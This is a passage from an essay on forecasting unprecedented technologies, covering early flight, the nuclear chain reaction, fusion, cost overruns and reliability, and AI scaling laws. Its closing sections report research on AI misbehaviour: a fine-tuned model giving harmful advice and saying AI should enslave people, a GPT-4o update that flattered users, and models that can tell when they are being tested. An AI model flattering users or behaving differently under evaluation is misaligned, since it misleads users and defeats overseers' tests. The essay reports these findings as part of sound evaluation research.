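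The arithmetic is correct, but a wing's lift also grows with the square of its speed. The larger machine can support itself by flying 1.41 times as fast (the square root of 2). Flying faster takes a more powerful engine, so size is a handicap, but the calculation can't show at what size flight becomes impossible. That limit depends on how much lift a real wing gives and how much a real engine weighs, and Newcomb supplied neither figure.

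Experimenters had already put much heavier things than insects into the air. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made glides of 300 to more than 750 feet before a crash killed him in 1896. Hiram Maxim's four-ton biplane rose a few inches in 1894, and a steam-driven model by Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution flew in 1896. Newcomb also thought a man-carrying machine would need a metal sheet a millimetre thick and as stiff as a board. The engineer Octave Chanute had instead stiffened wings by setting one cloth-covered wing above another and bracing them with struts and wires like a bridge, a method the Wright brothers adapted.

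Both sides of the debate over human flight appealed to birds. In 1909 testimony reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur Wright said that people had treated flight as the standard of impossibility, but that he and Orville came to doubt this because thousands of very different animals fly. Newcomb pointed out that the condor, which he took to be the heaviest flier, weighs much less than a man and struggles to fly after a large meal. He was right to ask about the difference in weight, because a ten-kilogram bird doesn't prove that something weighing a hundred kilograms can fly.

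The record of attempts to fly also looked bad. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights recall that Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, that Clément Ader's machine, funded by the French government, failed, and that two of the leading glider pilots died. Someone judging by those failures in 1900 would have predicted more failures.

Most of these people had concentrated on wings and engines. The Wrights thought balance was the bigger problem, and in the lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* Wilbur compared flying to riding a falling sheet of paper, which turns over and darts about. But they had trouble with lift too. The National Park Service reports that their 1900 glider should have carried a pilot in a wind of about 21 miles an hour with its wings tilted three degrees, but it needed more than 25 miles an hour and a tilt of almost twenty degrees. The larger glider of 1901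 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated.

Wilbur made his famous forecast after that second disappointment. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* gives the usual version, from a November 1908 speech in Paris, where he said he had told Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". He was recalling a private remark seven years later, and the number varies between sources. *Not Within a Thousand Years*, an online history of the brothers, has him saying on the train home that nobody will fly for a thousand years. The biographer Fred Kelly, quoted in O'Malley's *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors*, also gives a thousand. The remark is therefore good evidence that Wilbur was discouraged, but not of how long he expected flight to take. According to Kelly, Orville later said that the bad data had been encouraging in a way, because it meant "that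 more knowledge was needed, rather than that flight was impossible".

Measurement settled the matter. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan, and compared the lift of up to two hundred miniature wings. Engineers of the time calculated lift as

lift = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

where *S* is the wing's area, *V* is its speed through the air, *C* depends on its shape and angle, and *k* stands for the pressure of moving air. The accepted value of *k* was 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour). The brothers arrived at about 0.0033, which by itself removes a third of the expected lift, and much of the remaining shortfall came from the shape of their wings. They designed a successful glider for 1902 from the new figures, then a powered machine. Its best flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and by October 1905, American Heritage reports, a later model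 could circle and stay up for half an hour.

Newcomb had published another objection eight weeks before the first flight. He argued that only speed keeps an aeroplane up and asked of the pilot, "How is he ever going to stop?" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). Pilots slow down just above the ground while raising the nose, so the wings carry the weight almost until the wheels touch. In a 1906 essay collection, Newcomb still held that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. The demonstration of this seemed to him "as complete as it is possible for the demonstration to be" (quoted in Today in Science History). The Wrights had been flying for over two years by then, though few people knew it.

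The word "known" weakens Newcomb's claim, just as it weakened Landgrebe and Smith's claims about known mathematics. Newcomb compared flight with squaring the circle. Mathematicians have proved that squaring the circle with ruler and compasses is impossible, but Newcomb had only failed to think of a suitable design for a flying machine.

The optimists weren't reliable either. After his model flew, Langley wrote that the "great universal highway overhead is now soon to be opened" (reprinted in Library of America 2013). He believed he only had to enlarge the model, the step to which Newcomb's argument about size applies, but his full-sized machine fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903. A few years later, French experimenters predicted that they would surpass the Wrights within three months. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur noted that two years had passed since then and repeated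 his own prediction that an independent solution would take at least five years. (In the Paris speech he claimed to have given up predicting after 1903.) Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris in January 1908. This was sooner than Wilbur expected, unless a solution had to include proper roll control, which Farman's machine lacked.

### The chain reaction

By the 1920s physicists knew that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy, but not how to get it out. In 1921 the physicist O. W. Richardson told the British Association that atomic energy would be an "illimitable supply of power" if people could intensify and control it, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Energy in the Atom* (1921).

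Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about the same hope at the association's meeting on 11 September 1933. He was discussing experiments in which John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at atoms. He said that a reaction might release much more energy than the proton supplied, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way. He said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces the report of his speech in *The Times*.

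He was right about the method he was discussing. When a proton with half a million electronvolts of energy splits a lithium nucleus, the reaction releases about 17 million. But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, so the protons carried roughly three million times as much energy as the reactions released. Newspapers made the remark sound broader. A cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hopes of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine, but left out the point about averages.

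Rutherford may also not have meant his remark as a forecast. According to Backreaction's summary of his paper, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release atomic energy and played this down because he feared a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared the energy would be released before people had learned to live in peace. His fear doesn't prove that he misled people on purpose, but if he did, the case is better evidence of what experts are willing to tell the public than of how well they predict.

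The speech annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard, who read about it in London. By his own much later account, he thought of a chain reaction that autumn while waiting for a traffic light on Southampton Row. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If a nucleus that absorbs one neutron releases two, those can split two more nuclei, and so on. Whether the chain grows or dies out depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each reaction that cause another (this is not the *k* in the lift formula). After *n* rounds, one neutron has become *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 2, eighty rounds produce about 10²⁴ neutrons. If *k* is 0.9, only about two of every ten thousand starting neutrons are left after eighty rounds.

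Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work. In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium after bombarding uranium with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. In early 1939 Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means that people may die of it. This story also comes from Szilard's recollections.

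Within weeks, Szilard and Walter Zinn measured about two neutrons from each fission, and Fermi's group got a similar result. This meant that *k* could exceed 1 if uranium and other materials didn't absorb too many neutrons. A large test assembly of uranium and graphite gave a *k* of about 0.87 in 1941, and purer materials raised it above 1 the following year. When Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, they had good reason to expect it to work, although nobody had built one before.

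Nuclear chain reactions had a precedent that people had overlooked. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago. Hume's Philo had warned that people judge from a small corner of the world, and physicists in 1933 would have been wrong to infer from the lack of known examples that nature had never produced a chain reaction.

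### Ord and Yudkowsky's use of these cases

The philosopher Toby Ord tells these stories in *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, and Yudkowsky uses the same ones in an essay on warnings of AGI. Ord concludes that when eminent scientists confidently deny that a technology is coming, people have a reason to doubt that it will come but shouldn't bet their lives on the denial. Yudkowsky concludes that there will be no clear, agreed sign that AGI is near until someone has built it. He argues that outsiders probably still thought nuclear energy was fifty years away when Fermi's reactor was already running.

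*Failures in technology forecasting?*, a forum post written in reply, largely agrees with the conclusions but finds the cases less clear than they look, often because of details in Ord's footnotes. Ord writes in his main text that Szilard had his idea "the very next morning" after Rutherford's speech, but acknowledges in a footnote that the timing is uncertain and that Rutherford's pessimism had provoked Szilard to look for a way. The post also suggests that Wilbur Wright may have embellished his forecast or made it out of frustration. In any case, he made it privately, so it shows little about how far to trust experts' public statements.

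The point about Fermi is stronger. By "remote possibility" he meant 10%, which is far more than most people would understand by "remote". If someone gives ten inventions a 10% chance each and one of them arrives, the forecasts were good, so a single case can't show whether Fermi's was. One commenter replied that Fermi still thought success unlikely less than four years before he achieved it, and that this shows how little information even the best expert had. Both points are right, and Fermi's estimate may have been reasonable, but anyone who heard only "remote possibility" and stopped worrying would have badly misunderstood him.

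Commenters also disagreed about what Szilard's annoyance at Rutherford's denial shows. According to the post, it makes Rutherford's mistake less surprising, because the denial helped bring about the discovery. A critic replied that it makes technology look even less predictable, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen the effect of his own speech, and the post's author partly conceded. The critic seems right about unpredictability, but an expert whose denial provokes someone to refute it hasn't necessarily misjudged the evidence available at the time.

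Secrecy complicates Yudkowsky's lesson about warnings. The post points out that the American bomb project was a military secret, that Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president, and that most people who worked on it didn't know its purpose. By contrast, it calls AI research worryingly open. That was fair in 2020, but leading companies now keep the details of their training runs secret, which makes AI research more like the bomb project than it was. Still, outsiders can test the AI systems that companies release, which nobody outside the bomb project could do with a bomb before Hiroshima.

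### Predictions that failed

In January 1958, Cockcroft, whose protons Rutherford had been discussing, predicted commercial fusion power in about twenty years. His laboratory at Harwell in England had built ZETA, a ring-shaped machine that sent a huge electric current through deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The current was meant to heat the gas until its nuclei fused, as nuclei do in the Sun. The machine produced neutrons, as fusion would, and Cockcroft told reporters he was 90% certain that they came from fusion in the hot gas.

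His colleague Basil Rose checked the claim by measuring the neutrons' energies in different directions. In a hot gas the nuclei move at random, so neutrons going one way round the ring should have the same energies on average as those going the other way. Rose found that the energies differed. Electric fields in the unstable gas had driven some nuclei along the ring into slower ones. These collisions caused a few fusions but could never yield useful power, for much the same reason Rutherford had given in 1933. Cockcroft withdrew the claim in May.

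ZETA is a reason not to rely too heavily on existence proofs. People knew from the Sun that fusion releases energy, and in 1952 they caused it themselves with the first hydrogen bomb. Yet nearly seventy years after Cockcroft's announcement, no fusion plant sells electricity. The nuclear chain reaction had no known example when Szilard thought of it, but a working reactor followed nine years later.

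The founders of AI are famous for another failure, but they promised less than people often claim. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to study AI for two months at Dartmouth College. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve at the time, and improve themselves. They thought "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if a well-chosen group worked on them for a summer, but they didn't promise to finish in that time.

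Measured against those words, the 1956 workshop was disappointing but not absurd. People came and went, and they never worked as one team. The most impressive program there proved theorems in logic, but Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had begun it before the workshop. The organisers had also been applying for a grant, which gave them a reason to promise results within the period it would cover. Simon was much bolder in 1957, when he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

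Newcomb provides a third example of failure, which scientists had correctly predicted. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky, and enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd. Newcomb agreed with the scientists. He explained that rain needs moist air, so explosives over a dry field would have to bring in moisture from somewhere else, which is as hopeless as trying to move the Gulf Stream with dynamite. The experiments in 1891 failed, and modern attempts at rainmaking depend on existing clouds.

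The same man, in the same article, was right about rain and wrong about flight, and in both cases he argued that something essential was missing. No method can produce rain without moisture, but inventors needed his stiff, light metal only if wings had to be solid sheets. This kind of argument works only if the missing thing is necessary for every design, not just the one its author has in mind.

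### Which predictions people remember

Wrong predictions that something can't be built are better remembered than correct ones, which are usually forgotten along with the project because few people write popular histories of machines that didn't work. Most people who write about technology have heard that Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", but few have heard of the scientists who correctly predicted that rainmaking schemes would fail.

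The post calls Ord and Yudkowsky's cases a biased sample for this reason, and makes the point with likelihood ratios. Suppose historians have records of a thousand confident denials. If experts are right 99% of the time, ten were mistaken, and if experts are right only 1% of the time, 990 were. Someone who goes looking for four mistakes will find them in either case, so finding them hardly favours one hypothesis over the other. But the chance that four denials drawn at random are all wrong is about 96% if experts are nearly always wrong, and one in a hundred million if they are nearly always right.

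In the comments, Kokotajlo defended the examples by arguing that if only a hundred technologies have been really important, and flight and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of important technologies took nearly everyone by surprise. This is a good argument against the view that such surprises never happen, but it doesn't show how often denials are wrong, because that also depends on how many denials there have been. If experts reject a thousand projects and ten of them succeed, while ninety others that nobody had rejected also succeed, then experts denied 10% of the successes, but 99% of their denials were correct.

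People who want to predict whether engineers will build human-level AI need the second kind of figure. Calculating it would require collecting denials before their outcomes were known and then following up on all of them. Historians haven't compiled such a list. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom the post quotes, complains that arguments about long-range forecasting mostly consist of anecdotes. People who think such forecasting is possible cite predictions that came true, while skeptics cite failures.

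Predictions of success have left better records. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel judge the list. The panel found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications had come true, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. Because the whole list was published in advance, nobody could later leave out the failed forecasts. But it is one list by two people, and many of its entries were improvements on things that already existed. The steady fall in the price of computing may also explain much of the 80% success rate, so that rate doesn't measure how often predictions of unprecedented machines come true.

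### Whether and when

A forecaster can be right that something is possible and decades out about the date, as several of these people were:

| Prediction | What happened | Possible? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 1901: no machine to carry a man without a new metal or force | The Wrights flew in 1903 with wood, cloth and a petrol engine | Wrong | None given |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: nobody will fly for fifty years | He and Orville flew two years later | Right | 48 years too late |
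| Rutherford, 1933: no power from bombarding atoms in this way | Reactors use a different process | Right for that method | None given |
| Simon, 1957: a computer chess champion within ten years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 | Right | 30 years too early |
| Cockcroft, 1958: commercial fusion power in about twenty years | None by 2026 | Not settled | At least 48 years too early |

These cases are as biased a sample as Ord's, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. They do show that even people doing the work can get dates badly wrong, predicting them either too early or too late. Simon was thirty years out about chess but right about what computers could do, which counts against citing his error to reject forecasts of human-level AI. Wilbur Wright's case suggests that AI may come sooner than its makers expect, but Cockcroft's suggests that it may come later.

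Disagreement among experts doesn't help much in predicting when a technology will arrive. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports that experts usually disagree about what will work until something does. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed, and some Manhattan Project scientists thought the bomb might not go off. But experts also disagree about projects that fail, so their disagreement about AI is weak evidence of whether it is close or far away.

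The date of a first also depends on what counts as success. Korzekwa, who studied past inventions for the research group AI Impacts, found that the first version of a technology is almost always of little practical use. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message of a few hundred characters and failed after three weeks. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient. He thinks this is because inventors trying to make something work at all usually ignore everything else a customer would care about. He adds that improvement tends to be fast afterwards. He describes four such patterns but hasn't tested them statistically, and he thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

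Flight and nuclear power both fit this pattern. The Wrights took almost two years to extend their flights from 59 seconds to half an hour, and Newcomb's prediction that an aeroplane could carry only its owner was true of the machine they flew in 1903. Fermi's reactor produced about half a watt at first, and according to Europhysics News (2011), nobody generated electricity from a reactor until 1951. The atomic bomb is the clearest exception Korzekwa gives. Its makers had too little material to waste on a crude demonstration and needed a usable weapon quickly, so they solved many of the practical problems before the first test.

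If AI follows the usual pattern, the first human-level AI may be so slow or expensive that hardly anyone uses it. It would then fail the cost condition in Davidson's definition of AGI, and two forecasters could look at the same machine and disagree about whose prediction was right.

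## What can a prediction rest on when nothing like it has been built?

Fermi's team and the Wrights had no working example, but they had measured the factors that would determine the result. Most engineers who build the first system of its kind have some evidence of this sort. How useful it is depends on what they want to predict.

### Substitutes for a working example

An established law is the best substitute for precedent, because it applies to new machines as much as to old ones. Nobody had put a satellite into orbit before 1957, but Newton's laws had described the motion of moons and planets for more than two centuries. Engineers could use those laws to calculate that a satellite must travel at about 7.8 kilometres a second to orbit at a height of 200 kilometres, but not whether the rocket's pumps would burst on the way up.

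An engineer who has tested each part of a new machine, and knows how often each one fails, can estimate how often the whole machine will fail. If the machine needs ten parts and each works 99% of the time, it works about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). With a hundred such parts, the figure drops to 37%. The calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, so it leaves out the possibility that one part shakes another loose.

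Scale models can show how parts behave together, provided the engineer knows what changes with size. In the 1870s the English engineer William Froude towed wax models of ships along a tank to predict the drag on full-sized hulls. A model one twenty-fifth as long as the ship makes the same pattern of waves if it goes one fifth as fast (the square root of 25 is 5). The ship's wave drag is then about 25³, or 15,625, times the model's. Friction between water and hull follows a different rule, so Froude calculated it separately.

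Engineers allow for remaining uncertainty with a safety margin. A designer who expects a footbridge to carry 20 tonnes may make it strong enough for 40. The margin protects people if the crowd is heavier than expected or the steel is weaker, but it may not help against something the designer never considered. In November 1940, four months after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in Washington State, a wind of about 40 miles an hour made its deck twist back and forth until it broke. The bridge could have withstood the steady push of a much stronger wind.

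### Denials that rest on theory

A good theory can also justify saying that something will never work. People have tried for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, which would do useful work forever without fuel, and every attempt has failed. Physicists can reject a new design using the laws of thermodynamics, so they don't need to rely on the lack of precedent, as the objection to building intelligence does.

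In one popular design for a perpetual motion machine, hinged weights swing outwards on one side of a wheel and inwards on the other. The outer weights are meant to keep the wheel turning. But over a full turn each weight rises as far as it falls, so gravity slows the wheel as much as it drives it, and friction soon stops it. The first law of thermodynamics, that energy can't come from nothing, rules out every such machine.

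The second law rules out subtler designs, such as a ship that takes heat from the sea and turns all of it into motion. It sets a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

limit = 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot)

An engine with a boiler at 600 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) that releases waste heat at 300 kelvins can turn at most half of its heat into work. If an inventor claims 60% between those temperatures, an examiner can reject the claim without looking inside the engine. Newcomb's argument against flying machines could not rule out every design, because it applied only to the ones he had thought of.

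A critic could answer that thermodynamics also rests on experience. In 1847 the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz used the impossibility of perpetual motion as a starting point for the conservation of energy. But failed perpetual motion machines are a tiny part of the evidence for the law. Engineers and chemists use it every day to calculate what steam turbines, batteries and chemical reactions will do, and if it were wrong, those calculations would go wrong too. People haven't used the rule that minds come only from evolution to calculate anything they could then measure.

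### Costs, dates and performance

Military and industrial projects are useful for testing predictions about new machines because their planners have to write down a budget and a date, which can later be compared with the results. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962) of RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, compared the earliest and latest available estimates of what it would cost to produce 22 fighters, bombers, transport aircraft and missiles. The basic discoveries had already been made, and the projects were meant to turn ideas that had passed experimental tests into usable equipment.

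Two analysts separately adjusted the figures for inflation and for changes in the number of machines ordered. The latest estimate averaged 3.2 times the earliest under one analyst's adjustments and 2.4 times under the other's. Technical experts also sorted the projects by how large an advance each required. Costs grew by a factor of about 1.3 or 1.4 for small advances, 1.7 or 1.8 for medium ones, and 3.4 or 5.0 for large ones.

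A planner couldn't have corrected the estimates by multiplying them all by the same number. In the first analyst's figures, the ten projects with large advances cost between 1.0 and 14.7 times their estimates. Multiplying every estimate by the average, 5.0, would have set aside five times what some projects needed and only about a third of what another needed. The low factors are partly due to estimates made late in a project, when the engineers knew more.

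Marshall and Meckling could also compare dates for ten of the systems, which on average took 1.5 times as long as planned and were two years late. Most of the 22 systems missed some performance target, often for reliability, but usually by little compared with the extra time and money. This was partly because the armed forces insisted on performance, so when engineers ran into trouble, they took longer or spent more.

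Engineers can trade time and money for performance, which makes it hard to test a bare claim that something is "technically feasible". Marshall and Meckling point out that proposals seldom break physical laws, so engineers can almost always deliver the promised performance at some date and some price. The claim therefore means little without a date and a price. The prediction that engineers will build human-level AI one day has the same problem, because no number of failures would strictly refute it.

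Some of the military optimism was probably deliberate. The government usually paid contractors whatever a project cost plus a fee, so they had a strong incentive to bid low. Companies that build chemical plants with their own money have less reason to fool themselves about costs, but a later RAND study found that they underestimated them too.

### The pioneer plants

*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) examines why the expected cost of making synthetic fuel from coal and shale kept rising. Companies had built too few synthetic fuel plants to study, so the researchers collected data on 44 similar plants in North America, which made chemicals, refined oil or processed minerals. Most used some technology that was new at commercial scale, and a few standard plants provided a comparison. The 34 participating companies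 supplied more than 400 pieces of information about each plant.

For 40 plants the researchers had 106 usable cost estimates. They removed the effects of inflation, later changes to what the plant was meant to produce, new regulations, strikes and bad weather. The table gives each estimate as a percentage of what the plant finally cost:

| When the company made the estimate | Range that engineers usually assumed | Average in the study |
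|---|---|---|
| During research and development | 60–140% | 49% |
| Second stage | 70–130% | 62% |
| Third stage | 80–120% | 78% |
| Fourth stage | 90–110% | 83% |
| After detailed engineering | 95–105% | 93% |

At every stage, even the average estimate fell below the range that was supposed to contain the true cost. Companies often blamed inflation, regulators or the weather, but these accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall before the researchers adjusted for them.

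Most of the rest was predictable. Estimates were worse when more of the money went into unproven technology, when impurities had caused trouble during development, when the plant had more steps, and when the company knew little about the site and had done little engineering. An equation using these features and how complete the estimate was explained 83% of the variation.

Suppose a company has an early estimate of $100 million for a six-step plant. Half the cost is for unproven technology, impurities have caused moderate trouble, the process is still in the laboratory, and little is settled about the site. The estimate includes a third of the items on the checklist. The equation then gives a final cost of about $230 million. If the company knew just as little about the site but used only proven technology and had no trouble with impurities, the final cost would be about $125 million.

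New technology also affected how well the plants ran. The researchers had production figures for 43 of them and looked at the second six months after start-up, when the early faults should have been fixed. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of their intended output, and those with at least one new step averaged 66%. Plants that handled mainly solids averaged 49%, compared with 84% for those that handled liquids and gases.

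Each unproven step lowered expected output by nearly ten percentage points, but the total number of steps made no difference once Merrow and colleagues allowed for other features. Joining proven steps in a new order made no clear difference either. In these plants, tested components were a good substitute for a precedent. The researchers also found no link between pilot plants and later results, but too many companies gave incomplete pilot-plant data for this to mean much.

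Theory was a poorer substitute for experience. To choose the size of each vessel and pipe, engineers need equations for the heat and material that flow through the plant. They can take the numbers in these equations from earlier plants or calculate them from chemistry. According to the researchers' equation for plant performance, a plant that processes liquids, with two new steps and moderate trouble with waste, would run at about 91% of its intended output if all the numbers came from earlier plants, and at about 58% if they all came from theory. Engineers who relied on theory had to guess at more of the details.

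These equations probably look more accurate than they are, because the researchers tried many possible explanations on a few dozen plants and kept those that fitted best. They warned other companies not to apply the results mechanically. The participating companies also chose which plants to submit, and all of those plants had been built. The study therefore shows how far a finished first plant is likely to miss its targets, but not how many new processes never lead to a finished plant.

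### Airliners and reactors

The output of a chemical plant is easy to measure after a few months. It is much harder to measure how often an airliner or a nuclear reactor will suffer a disaster, because disasters should almost never happen and regulators want the answer before anyone uses the machine. The sociologist John Downer argues that regulators can get a trustworthy answer for airliners but not for reactors.

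*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) starts with how much testing it would take to show that an airliner's critical systems are reliable enough. Each must average at least a billion hours between failures. A single test system would need about 114,000 years to run that long, and running many at once doesn't shorten the time enough. Engineers therefore test for a lower reliability and install a spare. If a part and its spare each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

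This holds only if the two failures are independent. Birds fly in flocks, so if one engine hits a bird, the other is more likely to hit one too, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft. Engineers also have to decide whether a test resembles real use closely enough. To test whether an engine can survive a bird strike, they fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, since thawed ones are too dry, and they still argue about which birds to use, how many to fire and how fast. Small doubts of this kind don't matter much if an engine has to last a thousand hours, but Downer argues that they make a claim about a billion hours untenable.

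Yet airliners turn out about as reliable as their regulators calculate. Downer's explanation is that regulators really rely on the record of earlier airliners, not on the calculations. Those earlier airliners have flown an enormous number of hours and differ little from the new ones. Manufacturers adopt new materials and controls only after decades of use in military aircraft. They also investigate every crash and correct what caused it. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, for instance, investigators found that metal cracked at the corners of the rectangular windows, a flaw that pressure tests had failed to reveal.

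Reactors have no such record. There were only about 400 in 2011, and they differ in type, generation and how their builders adapt them to each site. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the nuclear age began, that wouldn't be long enough to prove the reliability that regulators require. So reactor regulators have to depend on tests and models, whereas airliner regulators only appear to. Downer cites estimates of one serious meltdown for every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, a far higher rate than official assessments predicted.

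Downer uses Concorde to show that even aircraft builders depend on the record. The supersonic airliner had new wings, new alloys and a nose that moved, and only 14 entered service. There was one crash in about 50,000 flights, which Downer reckons makes Concorde at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. The case fits his argument, but a single crash can't establish how unsafe Concorde was. Even if the true rate had been one in a million flights, there would have been about a 5% chance of a crash in 50,000.

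*Is Nuclear Power Safe?* (Collins 2022) replies to *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer 2013), which makes the case about reactors. Collins accepts that meltdowns have happened over a hundred times as often as designers claim they will in new reactors, but he denies that this makes nuclear power special. Engineers also gave assurances about every bridge and dam that later collapsed, he argues, and people responded by improving the designs. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to give up nuclear power because of a few disasters. But it doesn't show that anyone can calculate the rate of disasters in advance, and if anything it extends the doubt to bridges and dams.

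It is also unclear how new an airliner has to be before its predecessors' safety record stops counting as evidence. Downer acknowledges in a footnote that Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers saw the change from metal to composite materials as radical. He replies that this only shows how cautious the industry is. The risk is that any new airliner that proves safe will afterwards be classed as a small change, so that no case could contradict him. He needs a measure of novelty that people can apply before they know the result, such as Merrow and colleagues' count of new steps.

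The reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini also believe that nobody can demonstrate the most extreme levels of reliability in advance. But they defend statistical reasoning for judging what people can reasonably believe about a system, including whether its risk is tolerable. This corrects a sweeping version of Downer's argument. Engineers can test whether something fails less than once in a thousand hours in a few months, without a long history of use.

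### From small models to large ones

A company that is about to train a larger language model than any before it is in much the same position as Froude with his wax ships. It can train small models cheaply, measure their errors and extend the trend. The formulas that describe these trends are called scaling laws. A well-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

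error = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. The error is the average cross-entropy, which gradient descent reduces during training. No amount of training removes the 1.69, because nobody can always know which word comes next. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. At that error, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, while a perfect model would give it about 18%.

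Hoffmann and colleagues found these numbers by fitting a curve, and no deeper theory determines them. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and got 1.82 instead of 1.69 for the part of the loss that never goes away. The two versions differ by 0.04 for a model of Chinchilla's size and by about 0.10 for a model with a hundred times as many weights and tokens. Like any trend that no theory explains, the curve becomes less certain the further anyone extends it.

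OpenAI made the best-known prediction of this kind for GPT-4. According to its technical report of March 2023, it fitted a curve to the results of smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final error on a collection of OpenAI's own code, and the prediction was very close. Outsiders learned of the prediction only afterwards, so they have to rely on OpenAI's account of when it was made. The small models were trained with the same methods as GPT-4, which let OpenAI extrapolate from them, much as aircraft makers can predict how a new plane will perform when its design differs only slightly from earlier ones.

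Later work suggests that such predictions are usually good, within limits. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected results for 485 models and fitted more than a thousand scaling laws. They found that an error of about 4% was the best anyone could expect, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting values differ by roughly that much. That error is larger than it sounds, since 4% of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 is about 0.08, which is as much as the loss would fall if the model had infinitely many weights.

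People usually want to know whether a model will be able to write a working program or plan a journey, and ability at a particular task can change quite differently from average error. Suppose a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it succeeds in 11% of attempts, and at 95% per step it succeeds in 60%, so steady progress on the steps looks like a sudden leap on the whole task. Someone who knew the steps could predict the leap, but nobody has a list of them for most useful tasks.

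OpenAI had already run into this problem with GPT-4. It predicted the model's success on a set of programming exercises fairly well, but the model did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another test, in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results to see how common such surprises are. They found that performance on a task improved along a predictable line in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the error on a different sample of text, could change the trend completely. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a more recent example. Scores on them were so low that they puzzled OpenAI, but they rose sharply within months.

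Behaviour is harder still to predict. Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming examples in which the code had hidden security flaws. They then asked it a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming. In about a fifth of its answers, it gave harmful advice, said that AI should enslave people, or did something similar. The original model never did. A curve of average error would not have revealed this, because the extra training made the model better at predicting its new examples, as intended.

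Ordinary testing can miss such changes too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days, and later explained that its automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the results of the tests and the trial.

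AI tests also have a weakness that bird cannons don't. An engine runs the same way whether the bird comes from a cannon or a flock, but a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. When they compared one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People did better, at 92%, but even an imperfect ability to tell the difference can make a model's behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

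### The predictions that suffer most

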